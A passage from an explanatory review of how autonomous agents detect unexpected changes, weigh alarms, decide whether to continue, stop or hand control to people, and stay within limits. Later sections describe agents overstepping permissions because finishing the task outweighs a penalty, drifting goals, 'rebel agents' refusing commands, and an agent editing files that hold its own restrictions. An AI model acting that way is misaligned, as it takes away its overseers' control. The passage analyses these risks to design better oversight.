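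| Representation | 52% / 32% / 32% | 75% / 78% / 82% |
| Classes | 40% / 47% / 48% | 71% / 65% / 29% |

Before any change, the agent won 76% of its games. It was best at detecting changes in values it already tracked, and it missed more than half of the new kinds of object and action. This is roughly what we would expect from the limit on vocabulary. That limit explains the low figures for representation less well, since the agent had terms for positions and colour sets.

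Detecting more changes did not mean recovering from them better. The agent detected only a third of the harder changes in representation, yet won slightly more often than before. It probably adapted without detecting them, because its calculations used the current board whether or not it had flagged a change. It detected almost half of the hard class changes but won 29% of games, little better than the 25% expected among four equal players. The best competitor won 43%, although no competitor detected more than 24% of those changes.

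A trial counted as correct only if the agent raised no alarm before the change, so false alarms lower the detection figures. Even an agent with a 1% chance of a false alarm per game would fail about 40% of trials in which the change came after 50 games (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Gopalakrishnan and colleagues don't report false alarms separately, so some of the failures may have been false alarms rather than missed changes.

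Holder and colleagues also conclude from the whole programme that recovery does not directly depend on accurate detection. Some agents did well because their methods did not rely on the details that had changed. But this kind of robustness is hard to count on. *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (2026) tested agents that could not adapt, in games including the Prisoner's Dilemma and poker. The agents' robustness varied greatly with the class of novelty, and a strategy that succeeds under the usual rules may fail catastrophically under others.

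### Language models in altered environments

The most recent large test, reported in *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), used language-model agents that type commands into a computer. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues started from successful attempts at a task and used a language model to identify the assumptions each attempt relied on, such as permission to write to a certain folder. They then altered the task to make one of these assumptions false, without telling the agent. They kept an altered task only if the original solution failed and an adapted one worked.

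Seven models attempted 345 pairs of original and altered tasks, five times each. On the set built from the easiest tasks, average success fell from 84.1% on the original tasks to 53.4% on the altered ones. On the other two sets, it fell from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%. Models that did better on the original tasks did not always adapt better. In the first set, GPT-5.4-mini solved 94.5% of the original tasks and 61.9% of the altered ones, while Kimi-2.6 solved 92.7% and 74.7%.

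A change can lower an agent's performance because the agent fails to notice it or because it cannot work around it. To separate these causes, the researchers told the agents exactly what had changed but not how to respond, which recovered 72% of the lost performance on average. So most of the loss came from having to discover and understand the change while working, even though most agents encountered it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised that something had changed in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5% and revised its approach in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. Weaker models more often retried what had just failed.

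In the DARPA programme, the ability to characterise a novelty did not significantly help agents adapt, which seems to conflict with the language model results, but the two findings concern different abilities. DARPA's agents had to report the type of novelty in an agreed language, and knowing that a change is a "relation" may not help an agent choose a better move, whereas knowing that a folder is read-only suggests the remedy almost at once. The evidence from the language models is also only a correlation, and a more capable model may be better at both diagnosis and repair.

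Qwen3-8B, a small model, solved 11.1% of the altered tasks after ordinary training and 27.6% when half of its training tasks had been altered, with almost no loss on the original tasks. It solved 37.9% when it also learned to label each action as, for example, inspecting, diagnosing or revising. The test tasks were new to the model, but their alterations came from the same procedure as those in the training tasks, and the gains on a harder set were only a few percentage points.

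These agents could describe nearly everything that happened to them, since language models have terms for folders, permissions and software versions. The experiment therefore shows that agents can fail to adapt even to changes they have words for, but it does not test how they handle changes they cannot describe. GPT-5.5 also helped to create the altered tasks and judge the attempts, which may have favoured it. The analysis of recognition covers only altered tasks, so it cannot show how often the models suspect a change when there is none.

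### How many alarms are real

That missing figure matters because abnormal conditions are usually rare. Suppose 1% of an agent's steps are abnormal, and its detector catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of normal steps. In 10,000 steps, the detector flags 95 of the 100 abnormal steps and 495 of the 9,900 normal ones. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16%, are real.

In general, if p is the share of abnormal steps, d the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of normal steps that it flags, the probability that an alarm is real is

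pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

An agent that stops at every alarm would stop about once every 17 steps, and five out of six stops would be unnecessary. If each stop took as long as ten ordinary steps, the agent would be stopped 37% of the time, and its operators might well switch the detector off.

Flagging fewer normal steps helps much more than catching more abnormal ones. A detector that caught every abnormal step would raise the share of real alarms only to 17%, while one that flagged 1% of normal steps instead of 5% would raise it to 49%. The share falls as abnormal steps become rarer, and if only one step in 1,000 is abnormal, fewer than 2% of the original detector's alarms are real. Nobody knows how often an unanticipated condition will occur, so designers cannot calculate in advance how far to trust an alarm.

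The agent could wait for two alarms in a row. If abnormal conditions last and the detector's errors are independent, 78% of these double alarms would be real, and the agent would still catch 90% of the abnormal conditions. But false alarms often occur together, for example when a gauge sticks, and some dangers leave no time for a second reading.

A single alarm is still useful because it raises the probability of trouble from 1% to 16%, while silence lowers it to about 0.05%. A 16% chance of trouble is rarely enough to justify abandoning a task, but it can justify quickly checking another sensor. The agent can save more disruptive responses for alarms that a second check confirms.

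## From a detected violation to safe behaviour

Detecting a problem makes an agent safer only if it changes what the agent does next. A rover that detects a fuel shortage, for example, is no safer if it drives on regardless. *Assured autonomy* (2025) therefore treats monitoring as a form of control, in which a monitor should detect when a system has left its specification and then trigger a response that designers defined beforehand. Choosing that response can be harder than detecting the violation, because the agent has to judge what the discrepancy means and what would happen if it stopped.

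### The range of responses

An agent that finds a discrepancy can:

- ignore it and carry on;
- repair the plan and keep the goal;
- change the goal, as the convoy's escorts did when they went to identify the unknown contact;
- ask a person for advice, permission or a takeover;
- fall back to a safe state, for example by parking or landing.

The Goal Lifecycle, which Aha and his colleagues developed after goal-driven autonomy, distinguishes more finely between responses. An agent can adjust its current plan, generate new plans for the same goal, defer the goal until later, or drop it. Aha describes a program, GRIM, that uses this model to direct two simulated vehicles surveying a disaster area. GRIM predicts how quickly the unsearched area should shrink and sets a worst-case limit for the plan. The goal has its own limits, such as a deadline. If the vehicles exceed only the plan's limit,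 GRIM adjusts or replaces the plan. If they exceed the goal's limits, GRIM marks the goal as failed and drops it. GRIM can therefore choose a response without knowing why the vehicles are slow.

The design behind GRIM also gives each vehicle contingency behaviours. An aircraft can land if it detects a fault in itself, or return to base if it is short of fuel.

An agent that detects a discrepancy can often take a small precaution instead of ignoring it or stopping. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends scaling the response to the remaining physical margin and the severity of the possible harm. Minor uncertainty may justify only another look or a lower speed, while the loss of a safety-critical sensor may require an immediate fallback. Slowing down is especially useful because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A vehicle that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres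 to stop from 20 m/s, but 10 metres from 10 m/s.

### Which discrepancies are problems

Aha's group tested an underwater vehicle that had to distinguish a harmless surprise from a threat. While it surveyed an area, the researchers simulated an unexpected vessel nearby. If the vehicle detected only engine noise, it recorded a discrepancy, concluded that a vessel was in range, and continued the survey. If it also detected sonar pings, it concluded that a hostile vessel was searching for it and retreated to a safe point. When the pings stopped, it resumed the survey. The vehicle responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and in six trials in Chesapeake Bay.

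However, the researchers had written the rule that pings require a retreat. The vehicle had to detect and explain the pings, but it did not have to work out why they mattered.

Cox offers a more general criterion, defining a problem as a state of the world that limits an agent's choice of goals or actions. A hostile vessel may be a problem because it can make the survey area too dangerous to enter, but engine noise alone is not. Expectations help an agent judge whether it has a problem, since a violated regression expectation means that the rest of its plan may no longer work. But the agent may also need to know the purpose of its task. A puddle that a hospital robot can easily drive around does not threaten its delivery, but it may stop patients from using the corridor safely, so a robot that is supposed to help the hospital should report it. Investigating every surprise, though, would waste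 the robot's time, as false alarms do.

An agent can also recognise a real problem but make things worse by misdiagnosing it. Dannenhauer, Molineaux and Cox (2019), in *Explanation-based Goal Monitors for Autonomous Agents*, tested this in the video game Minecraft. Their agent had to collect wood from seven trees while hidden archers and arrow traps damaged its health. Either could cause a sudden loss of health, but the remedy depended on the cause, since the agent had to shoot archers and disarm traps.

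Three agents were compared on 50 random problems at each level of difficulty. The first ignored the attacks and kept collecting wood. The second chose an explanation for the attacks and pursued the resulting goal. The third did the same but also kept the alternative explanation and monitored the evidence for both, so if it looked for an archer and found none, it switched to disarming a trap.

With no traps, the two agents that explained the attacks did about equally well, because both correctly suspected an archer from the start. With traps, the agent that monitored its explanations did better. At the hardest level, with six traps, the agent that stuck to its first explanation did slightly worse than the one that ignored the attacks, because it spent its time hunting archers and took more damage. That difference was small and may be due to chance, but the mechanism is plausible. An agent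 that acts on an explanation should keep checking whether it still holds.

### Whether to continue or stop

Suppose an agent has detected a problem partway through a task. Success is worth 10 points, failure costs 100, and stopping is worth 0. If the probability of success is p, the average value of continuing is

10p − 100(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is greater than 100/110, or about 0.91.

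An agent that believes its chance of success is 0.95 expects to gain 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 points, so it continues. If the true chance is 0.85, the average result is 8.5 − 15 = −6.5 points. The agent's decision is right for its estimate, but the estimate is 0.1 too high, which is enough to reverse the decision in this case. Language-model agents have overestimated their success by much more than that.

The same error would be harmless if it did not cross the threshold. If the penalty for failure were only 10 points, the agent should continue whenever its chance of success was above 0.5, so it would be right to continue at either 0.85 or 0.95.

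If designers know that an agent is overconfident, it would be better to correct its estimates than to raise its confidence threshold, provided that the estimates still distinguish good prospects from bad ones. Adding 0.1 to this agent's threshold of 0.91 would give 1.01, which no probability can reach, so the agent would always stop.

Somebody also has to choose the values. If a failure loses 1,000 points instead of 100, the threshold rises to 0.99. To be 95% confident that its success rate is at least 0.99, an agent would need about 300 similar runs without a failure. It has no such record for a condition that nobody anticipated, and its designers may not know how bad a failure would be.

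Asking a person can make the decision much less sensitive to the agent's estimate. Suppose the person can tell for certain whether the task will succeed, and stops it if it won't. Asking then has an average value of 10p minus the penalty for asking.

| Option | Value the agent expects (p = 0.95) | True average value (p = 0.85) |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 4.5 | −6.5 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, at a cost of 1 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
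| Ask, at a cost of 8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

If the penalty for asking is 1 point, the agent should ask under either estimate, so its overconfidence does no harm. If the penalty is 8 points, perhaps because the person takes a long time to answer, the overconfident agent continues when it should ask. Making questions quick and easy to answer can therefore protect against bad estimates.

The benefit of asking depends on the quality of the answers. If the person approves every request without looking, asking only lowers the true average from −6.5 to −7.5, because each question carries a 1-point penalty. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that existing strategies for transferring control take account of decision quality, delays and the burden of coordination. It suggests using such strategies to decide when a modern agent should act, request information, seek authorisation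 or return control.

Some agents are designed to ask questions only in situations that seem risky. At the fourth level of autonomy in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), the agent involves its user only in risky or pre-specified scenarios. This saves the user time, but it makes oversight depend on the agent's ability to recognise risk. An overconfident agent may not ask when it most needs to, unless somebody has specified that situation in advance.

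### When stopping or handing over is dangerous

Stopping is not always worth 0. If its value is S, the agent should continue when

p > (100 + S)/110

Suppose a driverless car on a motorway can stop only in a lane of fast traffic, and S is −50. The threshold falls to about 0.45. With a true chance of 0.85, continuing has an average value of −6.5, much better than the −50 for stopping. If stopping were as harmful as failing, the agent should continue with any chance of success.

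"When in doubt, stop" is therefore a poor rule for a car in traffic, and an aircraft in flight cannot follow it. The aircraft has to carry out another plan, such as landing, which may also fail. Its decision depends on the chance that the landing will succeed, and it must decide while it can still land.

A rover can lose its safe option in the same way. Suppose it has 10 units of fuel, can refuel only at its base, and its model assumes that each move uses at most 1.1 units. It can go four moves out and still return, because eight moves need at most 8.8 units. But if each move uses 1.7 units, the rover will have only 3.2 left when it turns round, which is enough for one move, and it will stop three moves from the base. To return safely, it would need to detect the higher consumption and turn back after at most two moves. A fallback can fail for the same reason as the original plan if both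 depend on the same wrong model.

Giving control to a person also has dangers. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), a study of drivers' experiences with semi-autonomous cars, reports that a car may return control just when the driver is least aware of the road. The driver may not have been watching an approaching bend because they were relying on the system. One participant also described taking control by accident, which can happen when a driver flinches and grips the wheel.

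*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that an emergency button provides little protection if the operator lacks the information, training, physical access or time to use it. The system should tell the operator what hazard it has detected, what it was doing, what actions are still possible and how much time remains to respond. It should also record whether the operator has taken control. Otherwise, the operator and the system may each wait for the other to act.

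A machine can take a safe action while it waits for a human to respond. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a ship-control system that alerts a remote operator and chooses a fallback manoeuvre to use until the operator overrides it, so the ship does not depend on the operator reacting instantly. The accompanying study of what operators need during this interval was very small (n = 5), so it is more useful for designing the display than for estimating how safe the handover is.

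*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) proposes choosing who should be in control by comparing the expected future costs of autonomous and human control. The robot keeps control unless the person's advantage exceeds a threshold, which is lower when the person is more inclined to override the robot. Once the person has control, the robot can regain it only by mutual agreement. Like the calculation for continuing or stopping, this rule needs accurate predictions. If the robot underestimates the cost of its own control, it will hand over control too late.

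### Goal change as a safeguard and a hazard

By changing its goal from surveying to retreating, the underwater vehicle protected itself and could finish the survey later.

By changing its goal, an agent can also salvage part of a mission that has become impossible. *Goal Operations for Cognitive Systems* (Cox, Dannenhauer and Kondrakunta, 2017) proposes transforming an unachievable goal into a similar one that the agent can achieve. In a simulated domain with limited resources, this improved the agent's performance. One way to find the new goal is to move up a hierarchy of goals to a more general one. For example, a convoy that cannot deliver medicine to the hospital in one town might instead aim to deliver it to any hospital in the region.

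The user may want exactly that, but if the medicine was for a particular patient, the new goal is useless, even though it closely resembles the old one. The hierarchy that Cox and colleagues describe ranks goals by generality, so the agent cannot learn from it alone which details the user cares about. Repeated changes increase the risk. An agent might broaden its goal from one hospital to any hospital, then to any building with a refrigerator, and end up far from the user's purpose in small steps.

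An agent can also depart from its purpose without rewriting its goal. A ship that must keep hostile vessels out of a harbour might gradually learn to classify fishing boats as hostile. The wording of its goal would be the same, but its behaviour would be very different.

Aha's work on air combat shows how better performance can come with more independence. His group's Tactical Battle Manager controls simulated aircraft and can change their goals when, for example, a missile approaches or a plan is likely to fail. In 200 simulated battles against a version with all its main components simplified, it won 127 and lost 50. The comparison does not isolate the effect of goal change, and winning battles does not show that the program operates safely. The second most common reason for a new goal was the chance to attack a more suitable target. A human pilot can override the program's goals, but a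 distracted pilot may not notice that the target has changed.

Aha writes that goal reasoning is "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained". Most goal-reasoning agents follow their operator's commands and consider other goals only when the operator is unavailable, and even then they must respect the operator's intent. He calls for guarantees that agents will behave correctly whether or not the operator is available, but says these are harder to give in complex environments because nobody can predict every situation. The operator's intent may also be unclear in the situations nobody predicted.

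He also sees a need for "rebel agents", which can object to a command or refuse it while the operator is present. An agent might do so because it knows that a plan will fail, sees that someone is in danger, or faces an ethical dilemma. The warehouse robot from the earlier example could refuse to stack boxes in front of a fire exit. But it could also refuse a sensible command because it has misunderstood the situation. An objection is usually safer than a refusal because it leaves the decision with the operator, and a refusal is usually safer than pursuing a different goal without permission.

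A reasonable compromise would let the agent adopt a short list of protective goals on its own, such as retreating, holding position or calling for help, and make it ask before adopting any others. A needless retreat from a survey wastes time, whereas a mistaken attack could kill someone. But protective goals can also do harm. For example, an escort that retreats leaves the ships it was guarding exposed.

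### Managed autonomy

In 2026, *Intelligence as Managed Autonomy* proposed treating the surrender of control as part of an agent's intelligent behaviour. Under this proposal, an agent should detect when its reasoning is becoming unreliable, suspend that reasoning, try to recover, and give up control if recovery fails. The paper rejects the presumption that an agent should keep operating however uncertain it becomes.

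The proposed design, SMARt, has four states called Stable, Meta-cognitive, Assisted and Regulated. Roughly, the agent works normally, examines its own reasoning, receives help, or operates under external restrictions. Triggers specific to each field determine when it moves from one state to another. In a hypothetical warehouse, a robot might move from Stable to Meta-cognitive if two position sensors disagreed for two seconds. If it could not resolve the disagreement within ten seconds, it would have to move to Assisted and call a supervisor.

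The proposal describes these moves with a Petri net, a mathematical model in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. Conditions and time limits control the moves. Unlike an ordinary instruction to "ask for help when unsure", this model makes it possible to prove, under specified conditions, that an agent must escalate a problem and can reach the state in which others govern it.

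But the claim that the triggers preserve safety assumes that they are complete and sound. In the usual sense, complete triggers fire in every situation where the agent should hand over, and sound triggers fire only in those situations. Completeness is a very strong assumption for an agent that may meet conditions nobody anticipated. If dust gets into a rover's bearings and no trigger responds to its effects, the rover stays in the Stable state and the proof about escalation is irrelevant.

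Triggers that fired all the time would be complete, but the agent would never work on its own. Short of that extreme, more sensitive triggers raise more false alarms.

Another option is to list the conditions under which the agent may act and have it hand over control in all others. An omission from the list then leads to a handover instead of continued operation. This is safer when a handover is itself safe, but the agent must still detect that it has left the permitted conditions.

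SMARt's triggers can also adapt, so the agent's permitted scope can expand over time. This avoids keeping an agent under restrictions it no longer needs, but every change to the triggers reopens the question of whether they are complete. If designers or the system relax a trigger after a series of lucky successes, that trigger may be the one that would have prevented the next accident.

In *Managed Autonomy at Runtime*, Ramaswamy and Wang (2026) add five "gears" that control which actions an agent may take, while the four states control its overall autonomy. They tested the system on a simulated assembly cell with three robot arms, with fault sizes based on measurements of how real arms lose accuracy. Over 10,000 simulated episodes, it detected 99.6% of anomalies, compared with 2.1% for a single-agent baseline, and did so 3.5 times faster.

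These figures are encouraging for faults of that kind, but the baseline missed almost everything, so it was easy to beat. A detection rate also has to be weighed against false alarms. Ramaswamy and Wang prove that the arms will not collide "under the stated assumptions", but an experiment with faults chosen in advance cannot show how often those assumptions would fail in a real factory.

### Knowing a limit and respecting it

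An agent may correctly conclude that it lacks permission for an action and take the action anyway, because its planner gives more weight to finishing the task. Better self-assessment would not prevent this, since the agent's judgement was already correct.

Whether the planner stays within its authority depends on how designers represent the limit. If exceeding it carries a penalty of 20 points, the planner will exceed it whenever the benefit is more than 20. If the limit is instead a hard constraint, as in the planner that Basich and colleagues describe, no benefit can outweigh it.

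*S-Assess* (Wallace, 2005) places a hard constraint on an agent's decisions. The agent proposes actions and ranks them. Before it chooses one, S-Assess compares each with a separate model of acceptable behaviour, which sets out the actions that belong to a task, those that are compulsory, and the order in which they may occur. S-Assess rejects any action that does not fit the model, and the agent chooses the highest-ranked action that remains.

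Wallace tested this on a simulated agent that had to get, prepare and eat food. He deliberately gave it faulty knowledge, so that on its own it might preheat the oven repeatedly. He then wrote six models of acceptable behaviour, and the agent carried out the task 50 times under each. S-Assess kept the agent's behaviour within the model every time. The agent had only six actions and the models were correct by design, so the test shows that the veto works, but not that people can write good models for complicated tasks.

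If S-Assess rejects every proposed action, it raises an alarm but does not prescribe a response. Wallace suggests that the agent could do nothing, use more general knowledge to propose another action, or leave the decision to a person. Doing nothing respects the limit but may be dangerous for an agent that is already moving.

S-Assess keeps its data in the same working memory as the rest of the agent's knowledge, so designers have to prevent the agent from overwriting it. Wallace considered this easy for most agents and planned to add a read-only connection. It may be harder with more capable agents, such as a language-model agent that can edit files, if one of those files contains the agent's own restrictions.

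An agent's reasons for respecting a limit can matter too. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* notes that an agent can model how its behaviour affects which tasks people later delegate to it, but that gaining autonomy should not replace respect for the limits its user has chosen. An agent that obeyed only to win more freedom would have no reason to keep obeying once it had that freedom.

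Designers can avoid relying on the agent's motives by withholding the means to cross the limit. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends the principle of least privilege, which gives each model, user, service and robot only the capabilities its role requires. An agent without the password to a payment system cannot spend money, whether or not it understands that it shouldn't. But these restrictions also apply in emergencies. If a robot cannot unlock doors because it might let an intruder in, it also cannot let people out of a burning building, so designers have to decide in advance which emergency powers it should have.
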